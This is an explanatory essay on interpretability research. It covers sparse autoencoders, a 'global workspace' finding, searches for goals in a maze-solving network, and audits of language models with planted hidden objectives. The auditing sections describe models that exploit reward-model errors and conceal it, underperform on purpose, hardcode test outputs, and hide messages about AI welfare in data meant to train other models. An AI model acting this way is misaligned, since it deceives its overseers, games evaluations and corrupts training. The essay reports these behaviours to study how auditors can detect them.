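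The features can still be real, and the network's output provides an independent check because the autoencoder was not trained on how its features affect that output. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Deleting the feature made the network worse at predicting Arabic, as one would expect if the label was right. No single neuron did the same thing, so someone studying the network neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

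Bricken's team also ran the method on a network whose weights they had shuffled at random. It still found features for single tokens, but the team could not make much sense of the other features. So the richer features in the trained network reflected what it had learned, and not just patterns in the text. The method also found similar features in another network trained from a different random start. The median correlation between each feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

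It is less clear how much of the network the features explain. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the neurons' benefit for prediction, and using the largest list of features kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these numbers, partly because each further part of the network probably takes more features to explain than the last.

### When the assumed form is wrong

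The sparsity penalty can also change which variables appear. Suppose a network stores "this word is *the*" and "this is mathematical text" as two directions at right angles. When both are present with a strength of 1, two separate features add 2 to the penalty's sum. A single feature for "*the* in mathematical text", pointing halfway between the two directions, gives an equally good reconstruction and adds only √2, or about 1.41. So if the list has room, the penalty favors the combined feature even though the network stores two separate ones.

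This may be part of the reason one of Bricken's larger lists had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The team instead explains that the network really does have many similar features packed closely together, which a short list merges and a longer list shows in more detail. Both explanations could be true of different features, and it is hard to tell from the list alone which one applies to a given feature.

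Continuous variables cause a similar problem. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. The dictionary split this count across a family of features, each active over its own range of lengths, much as the network in the bus example stored its passengers in bands. Together the features traced out one curve, and the team understood the calculation better once it studied the curve directly.

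The features were useful, although someone who looked at only one of them might have concluded that the model treats lines of about 40 characters specially. The team had first tried probing and patching without the features, to test whether they were needed, and made little progress. The researchers later thought they had been probing for slightly the wrong quantities. The unsupervised method corrected their guess about the variable, even though it relied on an assumption about the encoding that was not quite right.

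### Weak results on practical tasks

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model. An ordinary linear probe did better than a probe restricted to a few of the autoencoder's features, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

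A linear probe has an advantage in this test because researchers fit it to the exact variable they care about, whereas the autoencoder's list of features has to cover everything in the activations. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), by Kenny Peng and colleagues, defends sparse autoencoders mainly on this ground. It recommends training a probe when someone already has the concept and labelled examples, and using sparse autoencoders when they don't yet know what to look for. One team used sparse autoencoders this way to audit a model with a hidden objective.

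This is a reasonable reply, and it fits the base64 and line-length cases. But accepting it means giving up the hope that the autoencoder's list would contain the network's own units, since the right units would presumably be good for detecting things too. The claim also becomes much harder to measure, because researchers can count a probe's errors but not the important features they looked at and failed to understand.

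In 2026 Nanda still mentioned sparse autoencoders as a tool for auditing models. He pointed out that they select features only for sparsity, so someone has to filter the list for the important ones. More recently, researchers have tried to remove the labelling step by training a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Some then check whether they can rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can express relationships that a list of features does not, but they may also include plausible statements with no basis in the activation.

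### The global workspace result

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported an unusually broad finding about language models and described it in terms from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can read it and the person can report it and reason with it. To illustrate the difference, the paper contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture, which run unconsciously, with an image that pops into the reader's head, which they can report.

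Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with representations that the model could put into words, and found them with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream *h* at one position would affect its final value at that position and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

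$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by this table and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, does the same without the table and works less well in earlier layers. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular text.

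The lens needs no labelled examples, but it fixes the list of possible variables in advance, because it gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction is therefore already named, whereas someone has to name the directions that a sparse autoencoder produces.

The words the lens produced were often neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. When the team asked the model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. The team could also swap one word's direction for another's. If the model had silently chosen soccer when asked to think of a sport, replacing the direction for soccer with the one for rugby made it answer "Rugby". When the model was reading a Spanish passage, swapping in the direction for French changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but it still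 continued the passage in Spanish.

To check that these directions were special, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation. The researchers then swapped each part for that of a new concept, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the first part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good causal evidence that a small part of the activations largely determines which concept the model reports.

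### Whether the theory came first

The paper gives two accounts of how the team arrived at this. In the introduction, Gurnee and colleagues write that they searched for representations the model could put into words and found, "rather surprisingly", that these also had the other properties of a workspace. Later they write that they designed their experiments around global workspace theory and meant to test its predictions.

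Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) provide some outside evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, and they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They write that the theory inspired the search. They also report Lindsey's account that the team looked for reportable representations and found that the rest of the network used the same ones for flexible reasoning.

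These accounts are compatible. Neuroscientists judge whether something has entered the workspace mainly by whether the person can report it, so a team that starts by looking for reportable representations is probably already using the theory. The theory also predicts that such representations are available for reasoning. But it is a theory about brains, and the researchers had no strong reason to expect a transformer, which lacks the brain's feedback loops, to work the same way, so they could still be surprised when the prediction came true.

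The theory therefore came before most of the experiments and very likely before the search, but it is less clear whether the theory came before the lens. The lens improves on the logit lens, which researchers had been using for years without any theory of consciousness. Some of them had already read the intermediate steps of a calculation from a model's middle layers. No public record shows when the team first built its version or what it was thinking at the time. By this report's definitions, the claim about a workspace is hypothesis-driven, but earlier observations had suggested part of it.

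Some of the evidence came only after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft. In it, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. They also thought the team's capacity estimate of 25 concepts at once was too high. Later analyses found that the model represents ambiguous evidence as ambiguous in early layers but quickly settles on one reading in later ones, and that the 25 or so words usually belong to only about six distinct ideas. The first result is close to a prediction that the theory's founders made before seeing the data. The second is easier to doubt, because words can be grouped into ideas in many ways and the new number is closer to what one would expect from the theory.

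Patrick Butlin and colleagues raise a more general concern in the same set of commentaries. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model will say, so we should expect these directions to have unusually wide effects inside the model too, even if the representations have little else in common and the model uses each in its own way. Butlin and colleagues still think the finding is significant, but they are not convinced there is a single workspace. The team also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes, which the original theory requires.

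Nanda repeated the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts that models have some kind of working memory. He says he had already suspected this for a simpler reason. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 before producing a word, a model has to store the 7 somewhere, and if many circuits might need a concept, it makes sense for them to share one direction for it. He declined to judge the comparison with the brain. He thought the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analysis done after seeing the results.

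His replication also found that when the model read ambiguous sentences, the lens showed tokens such as the Chinese characters for "what does this mean". Nobody seems to have predicted this, and early evidence suggested that these tokens affected how the model interpreted the sentence. The lens had fixed the list of possible variables, but not which of them would appear or when.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is incomplete. A concept without a single token of its own may appear in pieces, as "prompt injection" does, and the reader has to connect them. Other concepts may not appear at all. The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how they are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show what the model represents as having eight legs. At some positions the researchers could not make sense of the top words, and could not tell whether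 the words reflected noise, concepts with no short name, or something real that they had failed to recognise.

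## Whether the record carries over to goals

Researchers could check whether Othello-GPT represents the board because they could calculate the correct board for any game. The correct answers in modular addition are even easier to calculate. Nobody can write a program that calculates a network's goals, because people don't agree on what it should output.

People want to know a network's goal mainly to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tried. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al.) describes agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. If an agent trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, it may learn to look for cheese or to go to the corner. Both goals lead to the same moves during training, so nobody can tell from the agent's behavior which one it has learned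 until the cheese is somewhere else.

Researchers have at least three ideas of what to look for inside such an agent. *High level interpretability* (2023) defines an objective as the criterion an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions that lead to a target outcome. *Trying to isolate objectives* adds that an agent might store only a pointer to something in its environment that specifies what to pursue, rather than an objective of its own. According to shard theory, an agent has many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, which become active in different situations.

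Probes and patching also need something that changes from one input to the next. If a network has the same goal on every input, a probe has no differences to detect and patching has no different value to swap in. The goal's current target does vary, such as the location of the cheese in each maze. *High level interpretability* predicts that information about the target will be easier to detect than the parts of an objective that stay the same.

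In *Trying to isolate objectives*, an alignment researcher tried to find where a network stores its goal by training the network on one reward until it knew its environment well, then training it further on a different reward. If only the goal needed to change, comparing the weights before and after the second round of training should show where the goal is stored. But the second round also changed how the network acted, and the researcher could not separate that effect from the change in goal.

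The next idea was to reverse the change. If $M_A$ is the list of weights after the first round and $M_B$ the list after the second, the reversed network is

$$M_A - (M_B - M_A) = 2M_A - M_B$$

This network might try to get as little of the second reward as possible. The subtraction also damaged its general abilities, so the researcher briefly retrained it on the first reward to repair them. After that, the network showed no sign of avoiding the second reward. Weeks later, the researcher wrote an appendix asking what an objective is, and admitted that this should have come before the experiments.

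### A mouse that sometimes ignores cheese

Alex Turner's team made a more successful attempt with a network that Di Langosco's team had trained to move a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over a picture of the maze. In training, the network received a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it towards the top right corner.

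The team members wrote down their own predictions throughout the project. Before publishing any results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) asked readers for theirs in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or matched his hunches.

The readers disagreed widely. One gave a probability of 0.5% that the network had a single objective it planned around, and another gave 80%. The first reader wouldn't give a number for the alternative, that the network had several goals that became active in different situations, and wrote that it depended on the definition. Asked whether the team would conclude that the network had one sub-policy for cheese and another for the corner, the same reader replied "conclude what you want". No result could have proved this reader wrong without a definition of a goal that both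 sides accepted.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* how they found the part of the network that tracks the cheese. Their first idea was to run the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtract one set of activations from the other at a layer about halfway through. They called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the network's activations as the mouse moved, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time.

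Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. A channel in this layer is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the team moved the cheese. The team looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that visibly tracked the cheese in this way.

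Turner had a hunch that he could steer the mouse by moving the positive activations in channel 55, and he was so eager to try it that he forgot to write down a prediction. Setting a single activation in that channel to a large positive value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese.

The team compared mazes with and without cheese, so it had already guessed which variable to look for. It learned from the plots that the network stores the cheese's position as a spot on a map and has eleven such maps.

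### How well the steering worked

The team's later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), tested the eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should affect the mouse's moves only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. At squares where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner, the swap changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also have some other influence.

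An earlier version of this test was less convincing. The probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over all its positions in 30 mazes, changed by 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Turner thought this effect was a bit weaker than he would expect if the team's account was right. He also thought the average might hide large changes at a few important squares, and the later result supports this.

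To measure the steering, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability that the mouse would take each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. For a path of *n* steps, where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct move at step *t*, the score is

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Taking the *n*th root makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when it edited all eleven channels. If every step had these probabilities, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake would roughly double, from about 1.3% to 2.6%.

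Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found. Steering also worked much better towards some places than others. Turner estimated, without running the statistics, that editing about eleven activations would steer the network to the top left of large mazes around half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

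### The predictions that failed

The team's most instructive mistake was to expect two goals in the network, one of reaching the cheese and another of reaching the top right corner. In some mazes the mouse went to neither, and for a while the team dismissed these mazes as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were more complicated. This is a good example of a prior concept misleading researchers, although the team noticed the problem by looking at more mazes.

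Turner and colleagues also tried to predict from a maze's layout whether the mouse would go to the cheese. They expected it to be less likely to do so if it had to choose at a square far from the corner, because that choice would look less like the ones it had been rewarded for. Their regression showed the opposite, but Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner later reanalysed the statistics and found that this effect was an artefact.

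The reanalysis also weakened the evidence for one of the team's successful predictions. Turner had used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would matter, even after accounting for the number of steps between them. If the network's only goal were to get its reward quickly, only the number of steps would be expected to matter. The first analysis supported Turner's prediction, but the reanalysis found only weak evidence for it. The reanalysis found strong evidence that the number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner matter. Mini and colleagues were more confident about the straight-line effect, and reported mostly consistent findings in more than a dozen other networks.

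Some of the edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did nothing. The team also made a vector for the top right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one place in the maze. Adding the vector would then do nothing, because the network could already detect the cheese. If he was right, a vector from one maze should work in any other maze with cheese in the same place, and it did.

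### A goal or a belief

Grietzer's explanation makes it harder to claim that the team had found a goal. A reader asked why channel 55 was part of the network's motivation and not just its belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that tracks the cheese. He thought any motivation would look like ordinary computation once someone had taken it apart, and that people would find this strange the first few times they saw it.

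Turner is probably right that a goal has to be made of parts that are not goals, but that doesn't settle which parts his team had found. A mouse trained to *avoid* cheese would also need to track where the cheese was, and could have the same eleven channels. Editing channel 55 would then drive the mouse away from the chosen square. This mouse seeks cheese because of how the later layers use the channels, and Turner's team wrote that it did not yet deeply understand this.

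A student project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), studied the last convolutional layer, where many channels had a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". When the cheese was outside the training area, these channels often represented moves toward the top right corner. So researchers have found where the network represents the cheese and where it represents the next move, but the choice between the cheese and the corner happens somewhere between the two.

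*High level interpretability* starts by defining an objective as a criterion for choosing actions. If that is right, the layers that choose actions should contain information about the target but not about irrelevant objects. The researchers used probes to test this on several maze networks. They correctly predicted that the cheese's position would be easier to read from the middle and later layers of a network that seeks cheese than from those of a network that goes to the corner or one with random weights. They were also right that, when they put a red gem in the mazes, the cheese-seeking network would keep track of the cheese and the mouse but not the gem.

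These were real predictions, but the mouse's own position passed the same test as the cheese's, and nobody would call the mouse's position its goal. By the post's own account, its criteria can't distinguish objectives from other information the network needs to choose actions.

Even the measure was not quite what the researchers thought. They had treated the probes' accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A reader pointed out that if *X* is the cheese's position and *h* is any layer's activations, then

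$$I(X; h) \le I(X; \text{picture})$$

because the network calculates *h* from the picture and can't add information about the cheese that the picture lacks. The cheese's position doesn't become more available in this sense as the network works on it, only easier for a simple probe to read. The researchers accepted the correction.

The maze studies are evidence that looking closely at a network can reveal the parts that a goal uses. They are much weaker evidence that people will recognize a goal when they see one. *Exploring shard like behavior* (2024), a later study, still called the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question.

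### Four teams and a hidden objective

The maze researchers at least knew that cheese and corners mattered. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model an objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The language model first learned from invented documents that reward models make certain mistakes, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and to conceal this. Afterward, it also exploited mistakes it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than learning a list of separate habits.

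The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.

It is hard to say how much each method contributed. The training data included the documents about reward models, so anyone who thought to search for that subject could find something close to a written explanation. A sparse autoencoder could suggest the subject, but no team had the weights without the data, so the game doesn't show whether an autoencoder would have been enough on its own. Marks and colleagues also tried eight techniques in a follow-up study, but the people running it already knew the objective, so they didn't have to think of it themselves.

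The fourth team's failure suggests that studying behaviour alone was not enough, but this is only one team. In another auditing game that year, prompting also failed to identify models trained to underperform on purpose. However, Marks and colleagues used one technique that needed neither the training data nor analysis of the activations. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, which can reveal things it has learned to hide in its own answers.

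### Fifty-six more models

People can play an auditing game only once, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, starting with the model Marks's team had made. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models, so researchers can count how often an investigation fails.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on, one secretly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

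The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most versions of the test, use one extra tool. It then had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the test 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
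| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a second AI writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools all prompted the model without looking at its activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little, whichever of the four training methods was used. The autoencoder tool showed features only for 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears in special circumstances. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

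Autoencoders made a large difference in one case. A model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when asked about particular laws, and without a tool the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the behaviour in eight of 16 runs. A bottom-up search for goals is supposed to work this way, with a few suggestive features leading to better questions. But with each of three other tools, the investigator found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

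The investigator also missed behaviours even when it had evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. For the increasingly cheerful model, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

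A more capable investigator might have made better use of these clues. The models may also be easier to investigate than real ones, because training a model for one narrow purpose can leave traces that are easy to read. And many of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals. A model can grow more cheerful without having any aim, whereas the model that Marks's team made seemed to pursue one.

### Were the earlier mechanisms easier to find?

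People who think a search needs a prior concept can argue that the known mechanisms were unusually easy to find. In modular addition, researchers chose the task and knew the right answer to every sum. Induction heads show up as stripes on a plot, and a few frequencies stood out clearly in Nanda's network. A goal may not produce such a clear pattern. The cheese channels did, but only because each channel is laid out like the maze and the team could see where the cheese was.

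Those who favour looking first can reply that nobody knew these were signatures until someone had seen them. Tom Lieberum noticed the waves in the modular addition network before anybody was looking for them. Goals may have signatures too, and researchers may find them obvious after the first good example. Some discoveries also did not depend on a known task. Nobody had specifically trained the image classifier to have high-low frequency detectors, or the language model to have a feature that responds to text encoded in base64, but people understood both after studying them.

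This reply works well for features but is less convincing for whole explanations, because researchers have got these wrong even when they could check every answer. Chughtai's team had a tiny network and a task with an exact solution, and still mistook one algorithm for another. A list of right answers helped Stander's team correct the mistake, but a researcher looking for a goal wouldn't have one.

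The theory-first side can also cite cases where researchers had a clear concept before they found something goal-like. Anthropic's team knew what planning a rhyme would involve, and the researchers who found look-ahead in a chess network first decided what would count as look-ahead. The maze team had trouble telling a goal from a belief, which Wentworth would say is what one should expect from a vague concept.

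A vague concept can improve during the search. Turner's team began with two tidy goals and gave them up because of what it saw. Steinle's historical cases suggest that people often form concepts this way. *High level interpretability* started with a definition and still could not tell the goal from the mouse's position. A definition chosen in advance is therefore not enough if it is too broad. Neither side yet has a definition that would pick out the goal in even this small network.

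### The searches that nobody publishes

Failed searches often go unpublished, as Turner reminded readers when he asked for predictions. Suppose a proportion *p* of searches succeed, and researchers publish all the successes but only a proportion *f* of the failures. The share of published searches that succeeded is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If one search in five succeeds, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten, about 71% of the published searches will be successes. A reader who judged only by the published searches would think that searches succeed more than three times as often as they do.

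The maze project had failures too, though Turner reported them when he explained why he had changed his forecasts for the technique. He tried to make several vectors besides the one for cheese, and they did not work. After these failures, he lowered his probability that the technique would work on Atari games from 50% to 30%, then raised it to 80% a few days later because of new results. *Trying to isolate objectives* is public because its author thought sharing flawed ideas was better than leaving them in a document forever.

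Unpublished failures make it harder to argue from the known discoveries that a search for goals will probably succeed, especially since nobody knows how many people have already tried. They don't show that theory should come before examining networks, because failed theories go unpublished too.

Tests like AuditBench are a partial remedy because they report every run. The investigator failed almost two-thirds of the time without extra tools, a rate that could not be calculated from papers that report only successes. But this rate applies to behaviours that researchers had planted and could describe in a sentence. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for goals that arise by themselves in ordinary training, because there is no list of the goals that investigators missed.

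### Noticing, recognising and ruling out

The discoveries so far are good evidence that people can *notice* structure in a network without knowing beforehand what it is. If a goal uses parts such as the cheese channels, a careful researcher has a reasonable chance of noticing some of them.

Recognising that a structure is a goal is a separate step, and the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers recognised the board in Othello-GPT because they knew the game, and the hidden message in base64 because they knew the encoding. The maze team found channels that strongly affect where the mouse goes, but people still disagreed about whether to call them a goal. AuditBench's investigator saw the feature for programming formats but did not recognise what it meant.

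For safety, the hardest step is *ruling out* other goals, and the known discoveries provide almost no evidence about it. An auditor who finds that a model has the goal of pleasing reward models hasn't shown that it has no other goals. Marks's teams had to find one objective, and AuditBench's investigator has to guess one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove the original model's existing quirks, so an investigator might find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

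AuditBench also doesn't show what to conclude when an investigator finds nothing, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the investigator has to make ten guesses regardless of what it sees. False alarms are a danger, since models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

When an investigator finds nothing, considerable doubt remains, even if it never raises false alarms. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator finds it 58% of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. A model in which it finds nothing still has a 4.5% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If the investigator finds it only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest group of models, that chance is 8%, hardly lower than the original 10%.

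The maze team could tell that its account was incomplete because real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than its edits did. Nobody can make that comparison for a goal they haven't thought of. Nanda's team came closest to ruling out other mechanisms, but its modular addition network was small enough to test on every input. One of the AuditBench models hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is writing training data for another model. An auditor who didn't think to create that situation could test the model for a long time without seeing anything wrong.
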